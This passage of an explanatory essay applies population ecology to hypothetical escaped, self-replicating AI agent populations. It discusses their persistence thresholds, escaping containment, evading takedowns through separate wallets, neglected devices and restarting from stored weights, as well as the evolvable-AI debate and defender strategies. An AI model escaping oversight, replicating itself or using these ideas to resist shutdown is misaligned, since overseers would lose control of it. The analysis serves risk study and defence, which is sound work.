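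Copies of one AI model are more alike than the finches in a flock. They have the same weaknesses, and may use the same method to break into computers and pay from the same account. Qu and colleagues describe a design in which all copies use one digital wallet, which would let the developer stop them by withdrawing the money. Separate wallets would remove that weakness. Reid and colleagues note that on the open internet nobody can verify how many agents rely on the same underlying model, so populations that look unrelated may fail together.

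A coordinated response does not always remove every copy; the Conficker worm survived one. So c should be the chance that a response ends the population, which may be much lower than the chance that someone attempts one.

That chance may also rise with the number of copies. A hundred copies might go unnoticed, but a million could lead governments, cloud companies and device makers to act together against them. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the same fraction of copies is lost at any population size, but they suggest letting the fraction rise with size because larger populations are easier to detect. Extra copies beyond some number could then make a population less likely to persist.

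The timing of shared events also matters. In an example from Cadotte, good conditions double a population's usual growth and bad conditions halve it, and each is equally likely in any generation. The population has a 50 percent chance of at least tripling within two generations if conditions persist, but no chance if good and bad generations alternate. An agent population facing a crackdown every other week could therefore fare very differently from one left alone for months, even if the average takedown rate is the same.

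### How agents differ from animals and plants

Difficulty finding mates and inbreeding are two of the main reasons very small groups of animals fail. Neither is a problem for AI agents, and a single copy can start a population, as a parthenogenetic insect can.

AI agents can face other minimum sizes, such as the number of devices a model needs to run. In Anthropic's experiment, a model ran only when the researchers spread it over 15 TV boxes. If each box works 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, all 15 work at once only 46 percent of the time. With 18 boxes, at least 15 work at once 99 percent of the time. A count of infected devices can therefore be misleading, because 14 boxes can't run even one copy of a model like this.

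Agents that work together may also need a minimum number of copies. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, independent agents have no such threshold, because doubling their number doubles both additions and losses. Collaborating agents pool their work in one joint attempt to gain more computers, and larger groups succeed more often:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)·(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p(N) is the chance that N copies succeed, p₀ is the chance for a group of the tested size N₀, and β measures how much extra copies help. In their example, a group of 16 succeeds 10 percent of the time, but additions match losses only when the chance of success reaches 20 percent. With β = 0.035, doubling the group cuts its chance of failure by 2.4 percent, so it takes about 463 copies to reach that level. A laboratory that tested 16 would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that any number would be safe.

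This is a strong Allee effect. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy, chose its numbers for illustration, and do not know whether any present population is near such a threshold. The threshold is also based on average growth, which can be misleading when all the copies share one attempt. Suppose a success adds as many copies as there already are, and a fifth of the original copies disappear in every round. At 463 copies, the population then multiplies by 1.8 one time in five and by 0.8 otherwise. The average multiplier is exactly 1, but the geometric mean is 0.94, so over many rounds the population would usually shrink. The geometric mean would reach 1 only at nearly 7,800 copies.

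Different kinds of agents could help each other too. Cadotte models two lines that each shrink by 25 percent per generation when alone but reproduce faster when the other is common, for instance because one obtains passwords and the other obtains computers. If each starts with 1,000 copies and gets half of its maximum benefit when the other has 1,000, they total about 128,000 copies after 15 generations. Either line alone would fall to about 13. If both start below 250, both decline. Tests of each line separately, or of both together in small numbers, would therefore miss the danger.

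Agents might also choose better sites than animals can. People decided where to release rabbits and starlings, whereas an agent could compare providers, look for neglected devices and leave a network where copies keep disappearing. In the earlier formula for unsuitable sites, this would raise the share of attempts made at suitable ones. The advantage depends on how well the agent can tell a neglected machine from a monitored one, and defenders can set traps that look like easy targets.

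Agents also differ from animals in that their weights can be stored. A rabbit population is gone when the last rabbit dies, but an agent population with no running copies could start again from a file, much as a plant can return from seeds in the soil. A scheduled program, a person or another agent would still have to start it. If the model is open-weight, someone could also release it again, so new founders might still appear after defenders had shut down every running copy.

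### Adaptation by changing tools or code

An AI agent might read an error message and fix the problem without waiting for a useful mutation. Qu and colleagues place this ability at the last of their four levels of independence, where an agent monitors its own results, tests changes and installs the ones that work. Random mutation would almost never rescue a population of ten copies, but this kind of adaptation could.

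An agent's attempts to improve itself could also fail in ways that mutation does not. Qu and colleagues caution that such attempts can damage abilities the agent already had. Copies of the same model may all try the same useless fix, in which case 1,000 copies provide little more variety than one. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* notes that digital systems can share a learned behaviour across a whole population at once. This would spread good fixes quickly, but it would also expose the whole population to bad ones.

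### The dispute over evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, AI researcher Luc Steels and theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. In an account of the paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that evolvable AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design. It also says the researchers want humans to keep complete, centralised control over how these systems reproduce.

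They demand complete control because they expect partial containment to favour the AI systems that are best at getting around it, just as antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply.

This requires agents to differ in ways that their copies inherit. If every copy has the same model, tools and instructions, those that survive a crackdown were lucky or well placed, and their copies will be no harder to remove. Even if copies differ, partial control can work if it removes every existing variant faster than that variant spreads. Vaccinators, for example, eradicated smallpox without reaching everyone. Müller and colleagues' argument is stronger if it is about weak control that lasts for years, because this gives resistant variants both an advantage and time to appear.

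The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replied that today's AI systems are domesticated, because people choose the tests that decide which versions survive and mostly select for obedience. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the systems that Müller and colleagues discuss, writes new versions of its own code, but human-designed coding benchmarks largely determine which versions produce successors. Boudry accepts that agents reproducing in the wild would be very hard to stamp out, but he expects an arms race like the one between malware and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe.

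Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that the stakes are too high to wait for certainty. They point out that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, which could let them move from breeding to uncontrolled evolution. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that a rule of avoiding every imaginable catastrophe leaves out the benefits people would lose by following it, but he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

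Much of this dispute concerns whether AI systems would become selfish or try to dominate people, which Boudry thinks would take a vast number of generations in the wild. Persisting requires far less, as Conficker did it without having drives or evolving. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, similarly argues that self-reproducing digital agents could be invasive well below superhuman intelligence. The two sides mostly agree that an escaped population could last, but they differ over how soon one might exist. The history of malware gives some support to Boudry's expectation of an arms race, but most malware can't work out why it failed.

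### What defenders could do

Reducing the number of escapes lowers the risk even if nobody knows the success rate. If each independent escape had a 1 percent chance of starting a lasting population, cutting escapes from 300 to 30 would reduce the chance of at least one such population from 95 to 26 percent. Laboratories can also limit how many agents they run together until they know how larger groups behave. Crawley and Tanaka call this population pacing, and propose raising numbers gradually in controlled tests while measuring how ability grows. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity-related tasks cover groups of no more than 16.

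If agents escape, early action should achieve far more than the same effort later. Suppose copies start 1.2 times as fast as they disappear, and defenders remove 90 percent of them in one sweep. If there are ten copies before the sweep, one remains, and it and its descendants have an 83 percent chance of dying out. If there are 300, 30 remain, and the chance that they all die out is less than 1 percent. At the doubling time of three days used earlier for household devices, a delay of ten days means ten times as many copies. These are inferences from simple models, and defenders would also learn from a real sweep how to find the remaining copies.

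Companies should record failed escapes as carefully as successful ones to avoid survivorship bias. If they hide small failures, nobody will learn how often agents get out. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest asking of any system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would require developers of high-impact agents to record what each version inherits, including instructions, memory and tools, and to have high-risk actions logged independently.

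For each escape, a useful record would include how many copies ran, how long they lasted, whether any copy started another, and what ended them. What ended them matters because 50 copies that stopped when one account closed should count as a single failure. An agent that broke out of a test but never ran a copy elsewhere belongs in a separate count, like an insect that an inspector kills at the border.

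It would take many failures to show that the success rate is low. After 50 independent failures and no successes, the true rate could still be almost 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that it is below 1 percent at the same level would take 299 failures without a success, and the agents and defences would have to stay much the same throughout.
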